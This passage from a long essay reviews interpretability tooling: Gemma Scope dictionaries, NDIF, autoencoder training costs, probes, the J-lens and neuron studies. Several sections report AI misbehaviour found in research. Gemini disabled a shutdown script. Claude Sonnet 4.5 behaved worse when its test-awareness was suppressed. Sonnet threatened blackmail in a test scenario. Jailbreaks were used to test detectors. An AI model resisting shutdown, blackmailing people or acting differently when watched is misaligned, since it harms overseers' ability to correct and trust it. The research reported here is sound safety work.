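In the second collection, Google DeepMind also tried to fix feature absorption, a flaw that researchers had found in the first. A feature for words that begin with S might stay off for the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. Anyone who relied on the general feature would miss that word. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The features in the smaller dictionaries have to rebuild the activation without the rest,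 which encourages them to stay general.

Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, are available only for the two smallest models. The number of weights in these transcoders grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. To make training feasible even for the smallest models, McDougall and colleagues used a version of the kernels Leo Gao wrote for OpenAI. They also started from features they had already trained for single layers, and skipped features in later layers that duplicated an earlier one.

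### What people have done with them

A dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B has about 75 million weights and takes up 300 megabytes, so it fits easily on an ordinary GPU alongside the model. The collection's page on Hugging Face links to two free notebooks, one on using the dictionaries and one on training them.

Some uses still need a lot of computing. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a forum post by the team, recommends dictionaries of 262,000 features to most people who want to steer a model or find features linked to a behaviour. But for attribution graphs, it suggests that people may want transcoders with only 16,000 features, because the computation can become very large on bigger models.

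Google DeepMind lists research on hallucination, secret knowledge in models and training safer models among the work that the first Gemma Scope collection made possible. In one study of hallucination, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso and two DeepMind researchers found features that show whether Gemma 2 recognises a name. Turning up a feature for unfamiliar names could make the chat model refuse to answer questions about people and places it normally recognised. The two lead authors came from universities, but their co-authors had helped build Gemma Scope, so the study does not show how well people manage without such contacts.

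The second collection has had less time to attract users, but *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it to study further training on example answers. Hanna and Piotrowski's circuit-tracer had already used transcoders from the first collection.

Other groups besides DeepMind also supply dictionaries. OpenMOSS made Llama Scope, which covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When He and colleagues at Alibaba added their own collection in 2026, they still described the supply of open dictionaries as limited.

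Neuronpedia lets people work with many of these dictionaries without downloading anything. By 2026, its *gemma-3-12b* page offered the Gemma Scope 2 features and linked to tools for steering, attribution graphs and exporting data. Outsiders can also publish their work on the site. For example, the site's *Transcoders Enable Fine-Grained Interpretable Circuit Analysis for Language Models* page presents transcoders made by Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski.

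Neuronpedia's users depend on what its staff choose to run. When the site added the new dictionaries, visitors to its *gemma-3-1b* page could browse features but not search for them by typing in their own text, because live inference was not available for that model. They could check a label against the stored examples, but to try a sentence designed to prove it wrong, they would have had to download the model and write a few lines of code.

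### Sharing one copy of a large model

Some experiments need no dictionary but need a model too large for the researcher's own hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, takes up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, more than the memory of a server with eight H100 GPUs. A researcher would have to rent two such servers, at about $44 an hour, and split the model between them.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded mainly by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded so that many researchers can use the same copy. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works with NNsight, a free Python library:

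1. The researcher writes an experiment in a notebook, much as they would for a small model. NNsight records the operations instead of running them.
2. NNsight sends this record to the NDIF server. It shows where the experiment reads activations, what it calculates and where it changes them.
3. The server carries out these operations while it runs the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one receives the full record.
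4. The server sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its neurons to 10. The model then predicts "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code. Adding "remote=True" runs the same code on NDIF's computers instead of the researcher's own.

Anthropic's Garcon had also sent experiments to the GPUs where a model was running, but it ran any code a researcher gave it. That code could interfere with other people's work, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only a record of permitted operations and never changes the original weights. Several people can therefore share a model safely without waiting for it to load. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, activation patching ran faster on NDIF than on the researcher's own cluster for models of 3 billion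 parameters or more.

This arrangement suits patching and steering better than activation harvesting. In another of the team's tests, the network carried about 60 megabytes per second. At that speed, it would take 19 days to send back one layer's activations from Llama 3.1 405B for 3 billion tokens, the amount of text Goodfire used with Kimi K2 Thinking.

The team tested the 405-billion-parameter model with a group of early users in 2024. A student who knew which activations to patch could then run a patching experiment on it with a laptop and an internet connection. The model is about 3,500 times larger than GPT-2 small, on which Wang and colleagues had run the same kind of experiment.

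### Ninety autoencoders on two GPUs

People who need a dictionary that nobody has released can train one themselves. Wang, Hu and two colleagues did this for three open-weight models in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They worked at the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and used two NVIDIA A800 data-centre GPUs.

They trained 30 autoencoders for each model, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and learned from about 500 million tokens. The table shows how many hours the work took, assuming that the tests ran one after another:

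| Model | Training 30 autoencoders | Standard quality tests | Steering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 27 | 450 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37 | 36 | 480 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 69 | 690 |
| Total | 114 | 132 | 1,620 |

Training all 90 autoencoders took less than five days. Even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, 114 hours on two GPUs would cost $625. The steering tests took 14 times as long as the training because the model had to write answers for 100 features of each autoencoder, at several strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers, which cost about $450. The tests needed at most 36 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the team could have run several at once. But a group that budgeted only for training would have run out of money long before finishing the tests.

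The team tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They scored each autoencoder on both and compared every possible pair. A pair agrees if the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.298. This means about 65 per cent of pairs agreed, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

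The team then selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Autoencoders with more interpretable features did not benefit more from this selection.

This result suggests that a feature with a clear label is not necessarily a good way to control a model. It comes from small dictionaries, and Anthropic's largest had 2,000 times as many features. But the comparison needed many autoencoders that differed in only one respect at a time, which was practical because they were small.

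University researchers had also done influential work on transcoders. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained them for language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The smallest was GPT-2 small. The 2022 study of names had not explained that model's MLP layers.

### A million features on one GPU

The size of a dictionary that fits on one GPU depends mainly on memory. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by a Goodfire researcher with the user name chanind-goodfire, tested how much storing numbers less precisely reduces memory use. The largest dictionary, for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, had 1,048,576 features, about as many as Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

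Each feature has 2,304 encoder weights and 2,304 decoder weights, or 4.8 billion weights in all. Training also has to store a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change it, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages. If the gradients have the same precision as the weights, the memory needed is:

| | All numbers at 32 bits | 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 19 GB | 10 GB |
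| Gradients | 19 GB | 10 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 39 GB | 10 GB |
| Total | 77 GB | 29 GB |

The first version almost fills an 80-gigabyte H100 before the language model or any activations are loaded. The second leaves room for both. The program also had to calculate the scores of a million features for 4,096 tokens at a time, which took several more gigabytes. To save memory, it worked through the features in blocks and recalculated scores when it needed them again, though this was slower. Together, the two changes allowed four times as many features as before.

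The first attempt to save memory by lowering numerical precision failed, and every level of precision seemed to run out of memory at the same size. The program kept a few small quantities at 32 bits for safety, and whenever it combined one of them with the huge table of scores, it converted the whole table to 32 bits. Fixing this cut memory use by almost half. Finding such a mistake requires a good understanding of how the software handles numbers, even when working on one GPU.

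Low precision also caused errors that did not show up in the usual tests. On a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, the 8-bit version did about as well as the full-precision one. But on the first token of a text, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times larger than usual, its reconstruction error was 23 times as high. Stochastic rounding cut that ratio to about 2. Ordinary rounding always turns 0.3 into 0, so small updates can disappear, whereas stochastic rounding turns it into 1 in 30 per cent of cases, which keeps the average at 0.3.

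The run with a million features lasted only 200 steps, or about 819,000 tokens, which is less than one token per feature. It showed that one GPU can train a dictionary of this size, but not that the resulting dictionary would be useful. The quality tests stopped at 524,288 features.

At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take 27 hours and cost about $73. DeepMind trained its own million-feature dictionaries on 16 billion tokens. Training on that many would take 35 days on one H100 and cost about $2,300. An independent researcher could pay for one such run but would have little room for mistakes.

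### Training again on the same activations

Small groups can also reduce storage costs by computing activations during training and then discarding them, as EleutherAI's free library sparsify does and Goodfire's million-feature run did. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, but they added that this depends on the infrastructure. Discarding them may be better for someone who does not own large, fast disks.

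Researchers can also save a smaller set of activations and reuse it. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured how small that set can be, mostly using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the total amount of training the same but varied the number of different activations. With 1.28 billion training tokens, for example, an autoencoder could see 1.28 billion activations once each or 10 million activations 128 times each.

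Very small sets of activations gave poor reconstructions, but above a certain size, adding more made almost no difference. The table shows the smallest sets that came within half a percentage point of the best captured variance. Saving all 1.28 billion activations at 2 bytes per number would have taken 10.5 terabytes.

| Features | Different activations needed | Storage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
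| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 0.16–0.33 TB | 32–64 times |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 0.33–0.66 TB | 16–32 times |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 0.66–1.3 TB | 8–16 times |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 1.3–2.6 TB | 4–8 times |

A laptop therefore has enough storage for training a small dictionary. Repeating data reduces storage less as dictionaries grow, because twice as many features need about twice as many different activations. If this trend continued to 16 million features, the dictionary would need 20 to 40 billion different activations. OpenAI used 40 billion in total for its GPT-4 dictionary, so repeating data would have reduced its storage little or not at all.

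Repetition cannot teach a dictionary about a concept that never occurs in the saved set. If tokens were independent, a concept with probability p would be missing from a set of U tokens with probability:

(1 − p)^U

A set of 20 million tokens has about a 14 per cent chance of containing no example of a concept that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues chose the set sizes by captured variance, which rare concepts hardly affect. Someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour should probably save a larger set than the table suggests, or include texts in which the behaviour occurs.

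### Doing the whole job alone

Free libraries now provide most of the code for training, so a beginner no longer has to start from the very rough code that Neel Nanda released in 2023. SAELens, the library used in Decode Research's training guide, supports several designs, and chanind-goodfire used it for the experiments on precision.

*Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)* describes an autoencoder with 65,536 features that Drejc Pesjak trained on a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B. He found a medical feature that responded to both English and Spanish, and another feature that made the model assign jobs by gender stereotype more often when he amplified it. He presents these as individual examples and does not report how many features were as clear.

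Most of his difficulties had little to do with the theory of sparse autoencoders:

- Many features responded to commas, line breaks or the word "the", which are common and easy to reconstruct.
- Batch size seemed to make no difference, until he discovered that the program ignored the setting during validation and loaded about 81,000 activations at once.
- Labels from a language model made little sense when he used the base version of Llama, but were coherent with the version trained to follow instructions.
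- After losing a 48-hour job that ran out of memory without warning, he set up software to monitor the processors and memory.

He also learned to save the position of every token with its activation, since he could not interpret a feature without finding the text that activated it. He concluded that at some point "interpretability stops being a modeling problem and becomes a systems problem". Goodfire had to solve the same bookkeeping problem for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has over 300 times as many parameters as his model.

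Pesjak eventually moved to a shared computing cluster, so his experience differs somewhat from that of a person with one GPU. But he did every part of the job himself, including the parts that Anthropic had divided among a dozen people. One person working on a small project may need all of these skills, though the project requires less of each.

### Closed models

None of this helps an outsider who wants to know how Claude or GPT-4 works inside. A company's public interface returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but it doesn't give access to the activations researchers need to train a dictionary, patch a component, steer with a feature or build an attribution graph. Outsiders also cannot repeat the scaling experiments, as one commenter on the Sonnet paper pointed out in 2024.

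In 2022, Anthropic studied induction heads in its own 13-billion-parameter model, which outsiders could not access. But much of the best-known work at the time used GPT-2 small, and anyone with a GPU could repeat it. By 2024 and 2025, the most prominent results came from the closed models Sonnet, GPT-4 and Haiku. Outsiders could therefore check fewer of the best-known results, even though their access to closed models had not become worse.

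Joining a company's programme does not necessarily give outsiders access to the internals of its leading model. Anthropic's fellows work with its researchers but mainly use open-weight models. The best-documented partnerships also involve open models. Decode Research, for instance, built the interactive pages for Gemma Scope 2 with DeepMind. Such arrangements give outsiders advice, tools and sometimes early access to a release, but people who want to study the internals of a company's leading model usually have to work for the company.

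A company could give researchers more access to a closed model without releasing its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NDIF so that users never handle a model's parameters directly, and they encouraged companies to offer a similar service for closed models. They considered this technically feasible but acknowledged that companies may want to protect their models for business or safety reasons.

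Researchers can instead study the most capable open-weight model and hope that others work similarly. Open-weight models have become better substitutes over time, as the release of Kimi K2 Thinking shows. This approach is most convincing for general questions, such as how models store facts. It cannot establish why Claude refused a particular request, since Anthropic trained Claude with different data and methods.

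### Nobody has measured the narrowing

If access had narrowed, authors from a few companies should account for a growing share of interpretability papers, or the typical paper should need much more compute than before. Nobody seems to have tracked either.

The closest evidence is a survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues of 184 interpretability papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent, although much better open-weight models were available. The team concluded that engineering and infrastructure may have held researchers back.

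That is plausible, but researchers also choose small models because they are easier to understand. The team was presenting a service meant to solve the problem, and it took the papers it surveyed from another group's review, which may not represent the whole field. The survey ended in 2024, before most of the work with Gemma Scope. It shows that many researchers studied weak models, but it doesn't show whether fewer people could enter the field than before.

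The number of authors on well-known papers is not a reliable guide either. It rose from the study of GPT-2 small to Anthropic's papers on Haiku, which suggests that projects were growing, but Gemma Scope had ten authors and the much larger Gemma Scope 2 had six. Callum McDougall did most of the second project, using code that others had written for the first. Once a team has built its software, a larger project may need fewer people.

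### Who chooses the questions?

Research could also narrow less directly if outsiders rely on dictionaries from a few companies, because those companies would influence what outsiders study. DeepMind, for example, decided which layers to cover, what text to train on and which models should have cross-layer transcoders. In its 2024 announcement, the company said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research.

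There are signs that research has concentrated on Google's Gemma models. Wang and colleagues in Hong Kong trained all their own autoencoders, yet two of their three models were Gemma 2. Goodfire also used a Gemma 2 model for its experiments on precision. ARENA planned to replace the first Gemma Scope with the second in its course, which means many newcomers will learn on a Google model. If Gemma has unusual properties, researchers may mistake them for properties of language models in general. A flaw in the shared dictionaries can also affect many studies, and anyone who used the first Gemma Scope had to deal with feature absorption.

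McDougall and colleagues also published a list of problems they hoped others would work on. One was how further training changes a model's internals, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* examined a few months later. The list may not have influenced the paper, since people had asked the question before. The team was less excited about new designs for sparse autoencoders, and a student hoping to work at DeepMind might take that into account.

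Without Gemma Scope, researchers who lacked a large cluster could not have freely studied every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. Most would have studied smaller models or used other methods. The release let them study more questions, though DeepMind decided which ones became easiest.

Researchers have also criticised the dictionaries. They found feature absorption partly by examining Gemma Scope, and DeepMind then changed its training method. The company has asked outsiders to compare sparse autoencoders with simple alternatives and to check whether feature labels are accurate.

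Outsiders depend more on these companies when the model is larger. Someone who distrusts DeepMind's dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B can train 30 alternatives in 17 hours on two GPUs. Few people could do the same for all 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, so most have to either use the dictionaries DeepMind chose to train or study the model without one.

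## The return to simpler tools in 2025 and 2026

Most people have to use DeepMind's dictionaries as released, but they can still test whether the dictionaries are useful by comparing them with a simpler tool on a practical task. DeepMind's researchers did this in 2025 and changed their plans because of the results.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attempt to detect, from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, whether a user was asking for something harmful. They compared Gemma Scope features with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation x by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

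score = w · x + b

Gemma 2 9B's activation vector at each layer has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe on one layer has 3,585 parameters. A sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features for the same layer has about 940 million.

The probe learns from labelled examples, so the team did not expect a dictionary to beat it on prompts like those in the training set, but they thought it might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A classifier limited to a few features should rely on relevant concepts, such as violence or danger.

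The team made the test hard. They added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training, to some harmful requests. They also turned harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless requests different from those in training. One new harmless request was to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts and the final test had 3,850.

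The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not separate the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

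The dictionaries had lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. It would misorder about one pair of prompts in 20, up from one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether a better dictionary would fix this. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts.

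The dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two groups. The team corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also reported disappointing results, including from attempts to steer models and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. The team therefore made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still thought dictionaries could help explain puzzling behaviour, but suspected the field had invested too much in them.

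Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion after testing probes on many datasets. They too could use a dictionary to find flaws in data, but simpler methods worked about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that they had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, and that they were misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline, a simple method to compare against.

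*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a separate test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while capturing about 71 per cent of the variance. By comparison, Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had captured at least 65 per cent of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to find in real activations, but captured variance is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the right ones.

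These comparisons all required far less engineering than the GPT-4 dictionary. The difficult part was designing a fair test. If Smith and colleagues had not noticed the question marks, they could have built an excellent question detector and believed it detected harmful intent.

### Try the easy methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It gave as reasons that progress had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and complex tasks. Newer models also showed more behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising that they were being tested.

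The team regretted having spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be. It now wanted to judge methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that resemble the problems researchers expect in future ones. The company released the 7,500 dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, which was consistent with the team's view that dictionaries were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, the team recommended building a dataset instead.

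One of the main examples of this return came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team made a steering direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. In 2024, the researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet had mostly failed to steer it with directions made in a similar way, although they warned that they had used few examples.

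Steering the model took one subtraction, but interpreting the result was much harder, because a steering direction can have side effects, and the model might have behaved worse for reasons unrelated to the test.

A second example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* used the model's written reasoning rather than its internals. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down before finishing them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the reasoning and found that Gemini was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

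The team advised researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's reasoning before trying more complicated methods. For open-ended projects, it recommended checking for signs of progress after about two weeks. It noted that simple methods need less computing power and infrastructure, which helps people outside AI companies. But it did not rule out complicated methods, and thought that anyone who already had cross-layer transcoders should use attribution graphs routinely.

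The team thought that experience in interpretability remained useful because researchers had learned to consider several explanations and test them. It argued that designing a good change to a prompt is similar to designing a good patching experiment. If so, the skills Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small would transfer well, even to projects that don't involve studying attention heads.

However, the team said that projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 small needed a stronger justification, because their results might not apply to leading models. Newcomers can still learn on GPT-2 small, but they may find it harder than in 2022 to interest other researchers in their results.

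One commenter objected that this approach would discourage important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. Members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needed, but they expected researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked more freely. He found measurable tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research.

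### Reading activations as words

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Researchers can use it to read activations without labelled examples or a dictionary.

At its last layer, a language model turns the residual stream into a score for every token by multiplying it by a table of weights, W_U. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to earlier layers. It often produces nonsense there, because the layers in between still change how the model stores information. The J-lens corrects for those changes with one matrix for each layer ℓ:

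J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Each entry of J_ℓ shows how much a small change to one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ would alter one number at the last layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens, so it reflects what an activation generally makes the model likely to say. To read an activation, a researcher calculates:

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. To see why the correction matters, imagine a residual stream of only two numbers. At the last layer, the first is the score for "web" and the second the score for "spider". If later layers swap the two numbers, an earlier activation of (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). The logit lens would read the earlier activation as "web", whereas the J-lens would apply the swap and read it as "spider".

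The J-lens finds "spider" partway through Claude's layers when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. This experiment resembles the Texas experiment on Haiku, which used a transcoder with 30 million features. The J-lens is much simpler, but it gives only a list of words and does not show which parts of the model produced them.

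Anthropic also used the J-lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet never did so, but the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, Sonnet sometimes threatened blackmail.

The basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a straightforward program needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt to calculate the lens, or about 4 million in total. But the method doesn't require storing or shuffling activations, or training anything.

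Outsiders could use the J-lens almost immediately, because Anthropic released its code and Neuronpedia hosted a demonstration on open-weight models. *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on one of these models. By October, Kola Ayonrinde had led a project in the Anthropic Fellows programme to improve the lens. He noticed that some tokens add a lot of noise to the average. According to Anthropic, his version groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. An improvement like this depends far more on understanding the mathematics and having good tests than on running a large cluster.

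### Back to neurons

A model's own neurons require even less preparation, because training has already produced them. Researchers had turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped write *Zoom In* and had started the 2023 project in which GPT-4 explained fewer than 2 per cent of GPT-2's neurons well.

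*Zoom In* described a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its information over several dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron does. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, and he attributes this to the network's design. When he trained a version with ordinary modern improvements but the same size and data, he could easily interpret at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but had one neuron for cars in general where larger versions had several for different kinds of car.

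In current language models, a neuron passes one weighted sum of the residual stream through a function similar to ReLU, then multiplies it by a second weighted sum. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs, or poles, can have different meanings. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

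*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested whether a model needs its weaker neuron activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the strongest 8 per cent account for most of the model's performance, researchers can concentrate on those, which are also easier to describe.

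The Anthropic Fellows programme published two studies of neurons the same month. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John. It seems to have two meanings if judged only by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

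Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Steering also adds a fixed direction, but a researcher chooses the strength. A neuron's direction can therefore serve as a ready-made steering direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so training a probe is still the better option for someone with a few thousand labelled prompts.

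Beginners can try this kind of work with few resources. *Do We Need Sparsity Afterall* reports about 20 hours of experiments on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, done with TransformerLens as part of an application to MATS. It concludes that a dictionary was helpful but not strictly necessary for some limited experiments.

### The dispute over superposition

These studies are good evidence that many neurons are easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2023, but weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis itself. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly stood for related concepts, so a person could still make sense of them, but the fact had no neuron of its own. A model could represent far more facts this way than it has neurons.

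The 2.9 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. It would raise a loss of 2 to about 2.06, and even small increases in loss can correspond to large differences in training compute, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a model represents something dangerous through many weak activations, a researcher who ignores the weakest 92 per cent would miss it.

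Another objection is that all these figures for language models come from open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama. Closed models such as Claude differ in their training data and probably in their design, and either could affect how clean their neurons are. Cammarata's own results on InceptionV1 give this objection some weight, since changes in design made a large difference there. He reports similar findings for open-weight models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which makes it less likely that only small models have readable neurons.

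Goodfire benefits commercially if people think models are easy to understand. But it had trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking earlier in the year, so it was partly arguing against its own previous approach.

### Agents as analysts

Nobody could read the examples for every neuron in a large model, so Tigges and colleagues gave the job to AI agents, which ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The team then checked the descriptions in several ways:

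- A language model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

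The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these, because random text is usually easy to rule out. The description "boats" might pass even if the neuron responds only to the Titanic. The writing test is more convincing because a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to produce such strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues did not need a dictionary, but they still had to run the model on 10 billion tokens, over three times as many as Goodfire had collected from Kimi K2 Thinking. A researcher can study a few neurons with one GPU, but describing all of them requires fast inference and enough money to run the agents.

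Other teams also use agents. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose some of their neurons, and Google DeepMind counts investigations agents can carry out among the field's successes. None of these groups says that this changes whom it wants to hire, but it probably changes what a researcher spends time on. Agents can read examples and run routine experiments, but someone still has to choose the question and find tests that a wrong answer would fail. Cammarata describes a tool that listed unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that "boat" often came next. An agent using that tool could have repeated the error for thousands of neurons.

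### Where trained tools remain useful

Sparse autoencoders need much more preparation than the alternatives. These are the requirements for one layer with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers:

| Tool | Numbers to learn or calculate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None | None, except text for labelling them |
| Steering direction | 4,096 | As little as one pair of prompts |
| Linear probe | 4,097 | Labelled examples |
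| Jacobian lens | 17 million | 1,000 ordinary prompts |
| Autoencoder with 131,072 features | 1.1 billion | Usually at least hundreds of millions of tokens |

That preparation can be worthwhile when researchers do not know what they are looking for. In June 2026, Anthropic called sparse autoencoders a "valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour in its models. Its researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, then look for active features, such as one for distress. They can use these features to search other conversations or to build an attribution graph.

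The main difficulty is that an autoencoder with 50 active features per token produces 25,000 activations for a 500-token answer, many of which concern grammar or particular words. To reduce this number, three researchers on a project for the Fellows programme averaged the residual stream over a whole answer and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which would leave only 50 features to read per answer.

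They tested this on the middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one example, the model answered a number puzzle incorrectly. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder responded to digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one responded to wrong answers in number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which set of features described an answer more completely, it preferred the new autoencoder's features 77 per cent of the time. But those features were worse for picking out the right answer from ten, with 74 per cent correct compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder's.

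Some of the newer tools are complex. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool did better than agents with other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Training two language models with reinforcement learning takes far more machine-learning engineering than fitting a probe. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had shown a year earlier how often simple baselines match a sparse autoencoder. He and his colleagues also released trained versions for open-weight models, so outsiders can use the method without repeating the training.

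### Monitoring and investigation

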